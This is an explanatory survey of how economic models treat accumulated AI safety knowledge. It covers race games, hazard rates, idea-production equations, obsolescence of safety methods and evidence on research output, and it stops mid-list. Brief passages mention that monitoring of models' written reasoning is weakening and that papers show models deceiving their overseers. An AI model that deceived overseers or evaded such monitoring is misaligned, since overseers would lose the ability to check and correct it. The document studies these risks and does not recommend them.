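# Safety Knowledge as an Accumulating Stock in Models of AI Races and Economic Growth

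## What a safety-knowledge stock is, and what it means for racing pressure to ease

In economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) development, a safety-knowledge stock is the accumulated knowledge from past safety research, measured by how much it lowers later danger or the cost of making a system safe. The idea comes from growth theory, in which research adds to a pool of ideas that later producers keep using. In these models, what developers learn while making one AI system safe likewise helps them with the next, stronger one.

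Some of these models put the stock inside a race between rival developers. Racing pressure is the incentive that rivalry gives each developer to go faster than the developers would choose together. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The proposal makes sense only if safety research accumulates. It also requires rivals who are willing to wait, and it is not obvious that a growing stock of knowledge makes them more willing.

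### Races without a stock

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model has no stock of safety knowledge. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $A$, drawn uniformly from between 0 and $\mu$, and picks a safety level $q$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $A - q$, builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-m$, where $m$ is the enmity between teams, so at $m = 1$ losing to a rival is as bad as disaster.

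The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all start from the same $q$. One team now shaves its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $qm$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon qm/\mu$. The price is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance at

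$$q = \frac{\mu}{mn},$$

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $m = 1$, two teams settle on $q = 1/2$ and disaster has even odds. Five teams settle on $1/5$, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If everyone's capability is public, the two-team figure rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close second behind it has good reason to skimp.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the safety level with a budget that each firm divides between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they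 race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe caused by a rival would also hit a firm that stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well enter and hope to win.

Both models explain why competition can crowd out safety. But Fudenberg and Koh class both as static games, in which firms decide once and for all, so they reveal little about accumulation. Suppose the teams in the Armstrong race played it twice, with the same $\mu$, $m$ and $n$. They would choose the same $q$ both times. Care taken in the first round would not make the second any safer, and the losers' precautions would have no effect in either round, since only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. In the budget model, too, a firm never reallocates its resources in light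 of what it has learned. The models can therefore show how incentives depend on the number of rivals or how much they dislike losing, but not how incentives change as knowledge builds up. Armstrong and colleagues do describe teams trimming safety a little at a time in response to each other, but only to explain how play reaches the equilibrium, and the teams learn nothing along the way. They mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement but do not model it.

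### Stock, flow and hazard

To ask that question a model needs time, and it needs a quantity that carries over from one date to the next. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the safety research a company does this month. A stock is an amount that exists at a given date, built up from past flows. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, links the two through the safety yield $\sigma$, the knowledge that a month of safety research adds. At a constant level of effort,

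$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma .$$

$S$ is measured by the protection it gives. A stock of size $S$ multiplies the danger at any given capability and pace by $e^{-S}$, so adding $\ln 2$, about 0.69, halves it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) use the same unit. Gan sets $\sigma$ at 0.086 a month, which is an illustrative figure, not an estimate. At that yield, with capability and pace held fixed, the danger halves in about eight months and falls to 36 percent of its starting level after a year. It would stay at that level if learning then stopped, because knowledge does not decay in the equation.

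"Danger" needs a definition as well. The hazard rate $\delta$ is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding the hazard rate up over time gives the cumulative hazard,

$$H = \int_0^T \delta(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{probability of survival} = e^{-H}.$$

The exponential appears because each short interval multiplies the chance of having survived so far by slightly less than one. Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is $12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$, the probability of survival is $e^{-0.12}$, or about 0.89, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. It is below 12 percent because the risk in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The gap between cumulative hazard and probability is much wider when risk is high. A catastrophe probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative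 hazard of 1.39, and doubling that hazard raises the probability to 94 percent.

If the hazard stays at 1 percent a month forever, cumulative hazard grows without limit and the probability of survival is zero. The same is true of any constant hazard above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general rule that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative hazard over all time is finite, so the world has to keep getting safer. If instead capability stays fixed and the stock grows enough to halve the hazard rate at the end of each year, the yearly contributions of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and so on add up to 0.24, and the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 21 percent. The main reason to care about a stock, as opposed to a one-time safety level, is that a stock can keep growing and so keep lowering the hazard.

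### State risk and transition risk

How speed affects cumulative hazard depends on where the danger comes from. State risk accrues for as long as a given level of technology is in use. Transition risk, which some papers call step risk, comes from each advance. An EA Forum entry credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The usual example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, whose probability grows with each year of exposure. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a transition risk, with the danger spiking around a single event. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give another example in slides for a January 2025 talk, a virology laboratory working at the frontier of its field.

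AI development plausibly carries both state risk and transition risk. In Gan's account, state risk comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use, and transition risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

Suppose two developers with no stock of safety knowledge each have to cross the same twelve levels of capability, one taking a month per level and the other two. If the danger is a state risk of 1 percent a month, the fast developer accumulates a hazard of 0.12 and the slow one 0.24, so the fast developer is safer. If the danger is a transition risk of 0.01 per level, both accumulate 0.12 and speed makes no difference. (Speed would matter if advances made in quick succession were more dangerous than the same advances spread out, a case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for.) The slow developer is safer in neither case. A stock of safety knowledge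 that grows with calendar time can change this, because the slow developer then reaches each level knowing more.

### Spending, information and wealth

Three other things can lower danger, or seem to, and are easy to mistake for the stock.

Current safety spending differs from a stock of safety knowledge. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, a planner gives up part of today's consumption to reduce today's hazard rate, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate depends on current technology and current sacrifice. If the planner goes back to full consumption next year, the hazard rate returns to whatever the technology alone implies, however long the earlier sacrifice lasted. The model therefore contains no stock, even though safety may improve for centuries. Spending on research does add to a stock, but the two still differ,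 because a company can double its safety budget overnight without knowing any more than before.

Information about how dangerous a technology is does not belong in the stock either. Polborn (2025) studies a contest among rivals who do not know at what level of activity disaster sets in. If they found that level, they would know where to stop, but the finding would not make any higher level safe, whereas an addition to the stock does. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the productivity of safety research is itself unknown. A developer might discover that a year of research protects much less than it had hoped. It should then change its plans, but the discovery does not change the current hazard rate. Real research often produces both information about danger and additions to the stock, since an experiment that exposes a failure may also suggest the repair. If accidents then fell,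 the measured drop would not be enough to determine which of the two had caused it.

A richer society is also willing to give up more for safety, because it has more to lose and values an extra dollar less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, shows how large this willingness can be. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list this wealth effect separately from technological solutions to risk. The two differ because a society that suddenly became poor would want to spend less on safety but would still know everything its researchers had learned.

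### Four things that "easing" can mean

Gan's calibration gives an idea of how strong racing pressure might be. It covers a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through it in 18 months. Under a common rule, one development speed chosen for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, it would take 69. These numbers describe a scenario, and one of the inputs is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. To say that such pressure "eases" as safety knowledge grows could mean any of the following:

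1. Rivals choose a lower development speed.
2. Racing stops being an equilibrium.
3. The private reward for arriving first shrinks.
4. The same race, run at the same speed, becomes less dangerous.

A larger stock reduces danger at a given speed almost by definition, since $S$ enters these models as a multiplier on the hazard rate, but it need not slow anyone down. When Gan raises the safety yield by a quarter, the probability of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the race speeds up and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

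Slowing down can also make a race more dangerous. In the same calibration with a safety yield of zero, it only lengthens the exposure to state risk. Even where rivals slow down and safety improves, racing pressure in the strict sense may be as strong as before. If new knowledge makes waiting more useful, the common rule would slow down too, so the gap between what rivals do and what they would jointly choose could stay the same or grow.

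In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Neither the size of the prize nor the value of a head start depends on $S$. If anything, a larger stock makes the prize more attractive, because the winner is more likely to survive to collect it. If a head start counted for half as much, the labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50, the takeoff period would last 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. In this model, though, such a change has to come from the market or from policy, not from safety research.

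*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one policy of that kind to the Armstrong race. Under a windfall clause, firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner gives half its profits to causes that every firm values at 60 percent of its own gain. By the paper's formula, the effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. In the two-team race with unknown capabilities, the safety level then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops from 50 to 20 percent, even though neither team has learned anything new about safety.

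Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and a safety threshold $X$, the capability level that current safety knowledge can handle without risk. The threshold rises at a steady rate. When the hazard from exceeding it is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, where pacing means holding capability to what safety knowledge can handle. Both firms would earn more by pacing in this range, and they might well settle on it. But the best reply to a rival that always races is still to race, so a slowdown is possible but not assured.

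The hazard rules out racing at the top of the range, since the profit from a firm's own progress is the same throughout. Safety knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily calm a race. It makes racing easier to sustain if it enters the model as a lower hazard at every distance above the threshold, but harder to sustain if it enters as a threshold that rises faster.

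## How safety knowledge accumulates

In Gan's calibration the stock grows by the same amount every month as long as effort stays constant. Growth economists usually start from a different equation, in which the pace of research depends on how many people do it and on how much they already know. For safety research it reads

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R^{\lambda} S^{\phi},$$

where $R$ is the number of safety researchers and $S$, for the moment, is a count of ideas. Paul Romer introduced an equation of this kind in a 1990 growth model, and Charles Jones revised it in 1995. Leopold Aschenbrenner carried it over to existential risk in a 2019 draft of what became Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. Scientists in the draft work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that lower the risk of catastrophe, such as better containment in laboratories. Each kind of idea accumulates according to the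 equation above.

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas a year. If it is 0.5, they find only about 1.41 times as many, because some of the added researchers work on ideas their colleagues would soon have found. Aschenbrenner allows any value above 0 and up to 1.

The exponent $\phi$ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, as when a tool for looking inside one AI model speeds up work on the next, and negative if new ideas get harder to find, as when researchers fix the easy failures first and leave the hard ones. Doubling the stock makes every researcher 41 percent more productive at $\phi = 0.5$ and half as productive at $\phi = -1$. Romer's original model had $\phi = 1$, which lets a fixed number of researchers keep knowledge growing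 by the same percentage forever. Jones's revision requires $\phi$ to be below 1, and so does Aschenbrenner's draft.

### The long-run growth rate

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate $n$. Dividing both sides of the equation by $S$ gives the growth rate of the stock, $g = R^{\lambda} S^{\phi - 1}$. The first factor grows at rate $\lambda n$, which pushes $g$ up. The second shrinks at rate $(1-\phi)g$, which pulls $g$ down. The growth rate settles where the two cancel:

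$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}.$$

If $n = 1$ percent a year and $\lambda = 1$, the stock grows by 2 percent a year at $\phi = 0.5$ and doubles every 35 years. At $\phi = -1$, it grows by 0.5 percent a year and doubles every 139 years.

The share of researchers who work on safety does not appear in the formula. If a society doubles that share and keeps it there, the stock grows faster for a while, then growth gradually returns to its old rate. The stock ends up larger than it would have been by a factor of $2^{\lambda/(1-\phi)}$. With $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 4 at $\phi = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\phi = -1$. The society could keep raising the share, but only until every researcher works on safety.

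These results describe the very long run. A stock that is off its long-run path closes half the gap in roughly the time $R^{\lambda}$ takes to double, which is 69 years when $n$ is 1 percent and $\lambda$ is 1. The field of AI safety is much younger than that, so the formula is more useful for seeing which parameters matter than for forecasting.

If the number of researchers stops growing, $n$ is zero and so is the long-run growth rate. The stock keeps rising all the same. With a fixed $R$ and a negligible starting stock, the equation has the solution

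$$S = \left[(1-\phi)\,R^{\lambda}\,t\right]^{1/(1-\phi)},$$

which is a power of time. The stock grows with the square of time at $\phi = 0.5$ and with its square root at $\phi = -1$. Consider a field that is 20 years old. With $\phi = 0.5$ it doubles its stock in another 8 years, and with $\phi = -1$ it needs another 60. Either way, every doubling takes longer than the one before. Aschenbrenner writes that without population growth there is no growth in safety technology, which is right about the long-run rate but not about the stock itself.

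### Compute in place of researchers

Gan models a single AI lab over a takeoff period of 18 months, and the research input is compute, not people. Knowledge grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma(A)\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}},$$

where $s$ is the share of the lab's compute that goes to safety research. The multiplier $y$ equals 1 at the usual share of 5 percent. Half of learning at that share needs no dedicated compute, because a lab picks up some knowledge just from studying the models it has deployed. The other half has square-root returns. Quadrupling $s$ doubles that half, so learning as a whole runs only 1.5 times as fast.

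| Share of compute in safety research | Speed of learning | Months to halve the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5 percent | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 20 percent | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 55 percent | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100 percent | 2.74 | 2.9 |

The last column uses Gan's flat yield of 0.086 a month and holds capability and pace fixed. A lab that stopped capability research and moved all of that compute to safety would be in the 55 percent row.

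Gan's $S$ measures protection, whereas the growth equation's $S$ counts ideas. In Aschenbrenner's draft, each doubling of the number of safety ideas cuts the danger by the same fraction, other things equal. Protection therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, and a steady monthly gain in protection requires ideas to grow by a steady percentage. A fixed number of researchers cannot sustain that growth if $\phi$ is below 1. They would need from year 20 to year 40 to add as much protection as they added between year 10 and year 20. A steady $\sigma$ is therefore an optimistic assumption unless research inputs keep growing. In Gan's calibration they do, because compute doubles every six months and so does a 5 percent share of it.

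Even then, the two equations give different effects for a larger safety share. If compute replaces researchers in the growth equation, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the safety share quadruples when the stock is already on its long-run path, the stock of ideas at first grows twice as fast. As the stock catches up with the larger effort, growth slows to a third above its old rate after one year and a seventh above it after two. In Gan's equation, learning is 1.5 times as fast for as long as the share stays at the higher level. The difference hardly matters over an 18-month takeoff, because the growth equation also gives an average speed-up of about 1.5. Over ten years, that average would be only 1.1. Gan's equation is therefore a reasonable shortcut for a short takeoff, but it would overstate the effect of a permanent quota for safety research.

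The model may also be too pessimistic, because learning in it depends on the share of compute and not on the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests a version in which the half of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the lab's total compute. Total compute rises eightfold over the takeoff period, so a lab with a 5 percent share learns almost twice as fast at the end as at the start. This lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to 59 percent.

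The yield $\sigma(A)$ is the protection that a month of safety research at the usual share adds when capability is $A$. If the yield is flat, a month of work on today's models adds as much as a month of work on far stronger ones. It would fall with capability if stronger models were harder to understand and test. It would rise if stronger models did useful safety research themselves, or if the failures most worth studying appeared only in them. Dario Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* accepts this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could rely on.

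The effect of a changing yield on total learning depends on when capability arrives. At full speed in Gan's calibration, the first half of the capability range takes about 15 of the 18 months. If $\sigma$ tripled between the start and the end, total learning would be only about 37 percent higher than with a constant $\sigma$, because most of the increase would come in the last three months. If $\sigma$ instead fell to a third of its starting value, total learning would be about 22 percent lower.

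The timing of learning matters even when the total learned is the same. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also includes a yield that starts below the flat one and triples, adding the same amount of knowledge by the end. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is 78 percent with the rising yield and 75 percent with the flat one, because more of the knowledge comes too late to help with the earlier dangers.

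### Learning from deployment and from waiting

Labs learn from research, from using their systems, and sometimes just from letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the last two together. In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm does not know which. In each period the firm decides how far to scale the technology up, and it cannot scale back down later. Learning by doing happens as the firm develops or deploys the technology at a larger scale, which reveals more about its effects. Learning by waiting happens as time passes at a given scale. The two can also depend on each other, because some side effects show up only after enough time at a large enough scale.

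Learning by doing is risky because the firm may discover a harm only once it can no longer undo it. Learning by waiting is safer but delays any benefits of the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who does not know how the firm learns can get the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. The limit caps how far the technology can scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. Roughly, a firm that stays below the cap does so to be able to change course if it gets bad news, and that caution benefits society too.

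In this model, though, what accumulates is information about danger, which does not add to the stock $S$.

Koh and Sanguanmoo treat buying time for safety research separately, in an extension where a harmful technology can become beneficial at some rate per period. This is much closer to a safety-knowledge stock. If the rate were a constant 8.6 percent a month, the chance that the technology was still harmful would halve about every eight months, as the danger does in Gan's calibration. Expected danger would follow the same curve in both models, although the change is sudden in theirs and gradual in Gan's. But Koh and Sanguanmoo let the rate fall as the technology scales up, arguing that harms at a large scale are harder to mitigate. In Gan's notation, $\sigma$ would fall as $A$ rises.

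In Gan's equation, the half of learning that needs no dedicated compute is learning by waiting. It accrues at the same pace whether the lab serves many customers or few, and it continues through a pause in development. Gan's example, a lab studying its deployed models, sounds more like learning by doing. If the learning did come from deployment, a lab that restricted access to its models for safety reasons would lose some of it. The growth equation has no term for learning by waiting, so with no researchers the stock would stay constant.

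### Obsolescence

A method that makes one generation of AI systems safe may not work on the next. Developers often monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening in frontier models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

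The simplest way to include losses of this kind is to let a fraction $d$ of the stock lapse each year:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R^{\lambda} S^{\phi} - d\,S.$$

The stock stops growing when new ideas only just replace the lost ones. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

$$S^* = \left(\frac{R^{\lambda}}{d}\right)^{1/(1-\phi)}.$$

With a fixed number of researchers, this level is a ceiling. Without obsolescence, the stock would keep rising as a power of time, but any $d$ above zero eventually stops its growth. Halving $d$ multiplies the ceiling by four at $\phi = 0.5$ and raises it by 41 percent at $\phi = -1$. If the number of researchers keeps growing at rate $n$, the ceiling grows at rate $\lambda n/(1-\phi)$. Obsolescence then makes the stock smaller but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

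Knowledge about AI safety probably does not lapse with the calendar, however. It lapses when new systems arrive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* ties the loss to progress in capability:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma(A)\,y(s) - d_A\,\frac{dA}{dt}\,S.$$

Here $d_A$ is the rate of loss per unit of capability gained, so nothing becomes obsolete while capability stands still. The stock stops growing at

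$$S^* = \frac{\sigma(A)\,y(s)}{d_A\,(dA/dt)},$$

and doubling the pace of development halves this level. A fast developer does not lose a larger fraction of what it knew in crossing a given stretch of capability. It just has less time to replace what it loses.

One scenario sets $d_A$ at $\ln 2$, so that half of what a lab knows at the start of the takeoff period is still useful at the end. On Gan's full-speed path, with a flat yield and the usual safety share, the stock then peaks at about 1.05 around month 16 and shrinks to 0.94 by the end. Safety research has not slowed down, but capability is advancing so quickly that old knowledge becomes obsolete faster than research adds new knowledge. Without obsolescence, the stock would have ended at 1.55. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, obsolescence alone raises the probability of catastrophe at full speed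 from 75 to 87 percent.

Obsolescence also weakens the case for learning early, especially if the yield of safety research is rising. If the yield is flat and no knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time for a one-year pause devoted to safety research is the start of the takeoff period. If half of early knowledge becomes obsolete and the yield triples, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts the best time at about month 9. Waiting until then helps only slightly, reducing the probability of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

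### Evidence on the rates

None of these calculations uses a measured rate for AI safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan's figure of 0.086 a month comes from a forecast of how much a stricter safety regime would lower the risk, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* shows that moderately different forecasts would give values from 0.060 to 0.117.

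For the economy as a whole there is more to go on. Aschenbrenner's draft cites a 2010 paper by Jones and Romer for a plausible range of 1/2 to 2 for the ratio

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\phi},$$

where $\alpha$ is the elasticity of output with respect to ideas, meaning that 1 percent more ideas raise output by about $\alpha$ percent. The ratio is the long-run growth in output per head that comes with each percentage point of population growth. If population grows by 1 percent a year, output per head rises by about 65 percent in a century at the bottom of the range and more than sevenfold at the top. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the two ends correspond to $\phi = -1$ and $\phi = 0.5$, the values in the examples above. But the ratio does not pin down $\phi$ on its own. A $\phi$ of 0 combined with an $\alpha$ of 1/2 also gives the bottom of the range.

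In a 2017 paper that the draft also cites, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found sharply diminishing returns to research across a wide range of industries, meaning that it takes more and more researchers to keep ideas growing by the same percentage. The growth equation implies this for any $\phi$ below 1. Aschenbrenner takes the finding as a sign that the lower end of the range may be more realistic.

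It is much less clear whether safety research resembles the rest of the economy. Aschenbrenner assumes it does, for lack of evidence to the contrary. One reason to doubt this is that a safety method has to work on systems that did not exist when researchers devised it, whereas an engine keeps working after someone invents a better one.

So far, people have mostly counted effort. Rough estimates put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, or growth of about 26 percent a year. If that growth continued with $\lambda = 1$, the stock of ideas would eventually quadruple every three years at $\phi = 0.5$ and double every six years at $\phi = -1$. But no field can double its number of researchers every three years for long, and a headcount leaves out the AI systems that now do part of the research.

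Papers have multiplied much faster than researchers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. (A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the boundary of the category is fuzzy.)

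Between 2022 and 2025, the number of researchers doubled while the number of papers rose more than fifteenfold. Most of the papers probably come from people the headcount misses. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. If the headcount were complete, each researcher would have become almost eight times as productive, whereas Bloom et al. found that research productivity fell in other fields.

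Even a perfect count of papers would not measure protection. If ten groups publish the same fix, their ten papers add only one fix to the stock. A paper that demonstrates a new way for models to deceive their overseers adds information about danger, but it protects no one until somebody finds a remedy and developers adopt it, and then only for as long as the remedy works on newer models. Since 2019 the three conferences have accepted 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 9 on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model with bad goals. This does not mean that interpretability has produced 73 times as much safety as control.

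Compute shares are no better as a measure of protection. Anthropic estimated, from best-effort labels, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. This estimate is close to a measurement of $s$, but it gives no information about $\sigma$. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that testing the model would require the rate at which particular pieces of safety work reduce the assessed hazard. Any such assessment has to rely heavily on judgment, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no accident record that could show an improvement.

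## How accumulated knowledge lowers risk or the cost of safety

Besides an equation for how the stock grows, a model needs one for what the stock does. Economists have used four forms.

| Form | Equation | Effect of more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $\delta = \delta_1 S^{-\eta}$ | Each doubling of the stock cuts the hazard rate by the same fraction |
| Exponential | $\delta = \delta_0 e^{-S}$ | Each added unit cuts the hazard rate by the same fraction |
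| Threshold | $\delta = 0$ if $A \le X$, and $\delta > 0$ if $A > X$ | $X$ rises, so more capable systems carry no risk |
| Cost | $c(q, S)$, falling in $S$ | A given safety level $q$ becomes cheaper |

The exponent $\eta$ measures how strongly knowledge reduces danger. The constants $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ are the hazard rates at $S = 1$ and $S = 0$, and $c$ is what a developer gives up to reach safety level $q$.

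The power and exponential forms can require very different amounts of research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator caps the hazard at 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, keeping the most capable system of the takeoff period in use would create a hazard about 57 times the cap. To meet the cap under the exponential form, the lab needs $\ln 57 \approx 4$ units of knowledge, which it could produce in about 17 months with all compute in safety research. Under the power form, the stock has to grow by a factor of $57^{1/\eta}$, or about 850 at $\eta = 0.6$ and about 25,000 at $\eta = 0.4$.

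The two forms can describe the same research in different units, because a power-form stock of ideas gives protection equal to $\eta$ times the logarithm of the stock. They differ mainly in the growth they assume. For protection to rise by 0.086 a month, as in Gan's calibration, the number of ideas would have to double about every five months at $\eta = 0.6$ and about every three at $\eta = 0.4$. Even the annual count of AI safety papers at the three big conferences doubled only about every nine months between 2022 and 2025.

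### With capability and research effort fixed

Suppose capability stands still and the number of safety researchers never changes. From the previous section, the stock then grows in proportion to $t^{1/(1-\phi)}$, where $t$ is the age of the field. Putting this into the power form gives

$$\delta \propto t^{-\eta/(1-\phi)}.$$

The area under this curve, from today to the end of time, is finite only if the exponent on $t$ is steeper than $-1$. So long-run survival is possible only if

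$$\eta > 1-\phi.$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, an $\eta$ of 0.6 passes and an $\eta$ of 0.4 fails.

If a field is 20 years old and the current hazard is 1 percent a year, then with $\eta = 0.6$ the future cumulative hazard is 1.0, and the chance of surviving forever is 37 percent. With $\eta = 0.4$, the hazard also falls toward zero, but too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. After 620 years, the hazard is a sixteenth of its present level and the chance of having survived is 37 percent. That chance falls to 14 percent after about 4,800 years and to zero in the limit.

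The condition is harder to meet if new ideas get harder to find. At $\phi = -1$, $\eta$ has to exceed 2, so each doubling of the stock has to cut the hazard by more than three quarters. The condition also assumes a fixed number of researchers. If that number grows at a constant percentage rate, the stock does too in the long run, and any $\eta$ above zero is enough. If the number of researchers is fixed and a fraction of knowledge lapses every year, the stock levels off, the hazard stops falling, and no $\eta$ is enough.

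The exponential form with a steady safety yield is much more forgiving. The hazard after $t$ months is $\delta_0 e^{-\sigma t}$, and over all time it adds up to

$$\int_0^\infty \delta_0 e^{-\sigma t}\,dt = \frac{\delta_0}{\sigma},$$

which is finite for any $\sigma$ above zero. At Gan's yield, one year of learning adds 1.03 units and leaves 36 percent of the danger. A hazard that starts at 1 percent a month therefore has a cumulative total of 0.116, or about an 11 percent chance that the catastrophe ever happens. Almost two thirds of that total comes in the first year.

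A finite total hazard can still be disastrous. At the end of Gan's full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is about 0.60 a month, even after 18 months of learning. If capability then stopped and learning continued at the usual rate, the remaining cumulative hazard would be $0.60/0.086$, or about 7, and the chance of surviving it would be about one in a thousand. Gan's 75 percent figure leaves this hazard out because the model assumes that danger ends with the takeoff. That could happen, for instance, if a very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Gan's results therefore depend less on the exponential form, which keeps the total hazard finite, than on the assumption about when the danger stops.

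In the threshold form, risk can end completely at a definite date. Fudenberg and Koh write the hazard rate as

$$\delta = \delta_0 + f(A - X) \quad \text{when } A > X,$$

and as zero otherwise. Here $\delta_0$ is a possible jump at the threshold, and $f$ starts at zero and never falls as the gap widens. Suppose the capability frontier is twelve months of full-speed development above the threshold, the hazard there is a flat 1 percent a month, and the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development. If capability stops, the threshold catches up in 24 months. The cumulative hazard is 0.24, the probability of catastrophe is 21 percent, and there is no risk afterwards. If the threshold rises at three quarters of the maximum speed, it catches up in 16 months and the probability is 15 percent.

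With a flat hazard, knowledge that narrows the gap without closing it doesn't reduce today's danger, but it does bring forward the date when the danger ends. Fudenberg and Koh also allow a hazard that rises with the gap, which they assume does so less and less steeply. An addition to the threshold then lowers the hazard more when the gap is small than when it is large. The exponential form instead has diminishing returns, since the first unit removes 63 percent of the original hazard and the second only 23 percent.

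A threshold seems most plausible when safety depends on one method that works until systems become capable enough to defeat it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning might be such a method. If many unrelated failures could cause a catastrophe, a gradual decline in risk seems more plausible, because fixing one failure would leave the others in place.

### When capability grows too

None of these calculations allows capability to advance, which is the reason for doing safety research in the first place. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft puts both sides into one equation:

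$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\, C^{\varepsilon} H^{-\beta}.$$

$C$ is total consumption and $H$ is the total output of safety goods (here, $H$ is not the cumulative hazard). Safety goods include pollution controls, laboratory protection and the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear launch. A 1 percent increase in consumption raises the hazard by about $\varepsilon$ percent, and a 1 percent increase in safety output lowers it by about $\beta$ percent.

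Knowledge enters through $H$. Making safety goods takes workers as well as ideas, since somebody still has to install a better lock. In the draft, safety output per worker is proportional to the number of safety ideas raised to the power $\alpha$, the output elasticity from the previous section. With the number of safety workers fixed, this gives the power form with $\eta = \alpha\beta$.

Now let a society keep constant shares of its workers and scientists in safety. Consumption ideas and safety ideas grow at the same long-run rate, and so do $C$ and $H$. If that common rate is $G$, the hazard grows at the rate

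$$(\varepsilon - \beta)\,G.$$

There are three possible outcomes:

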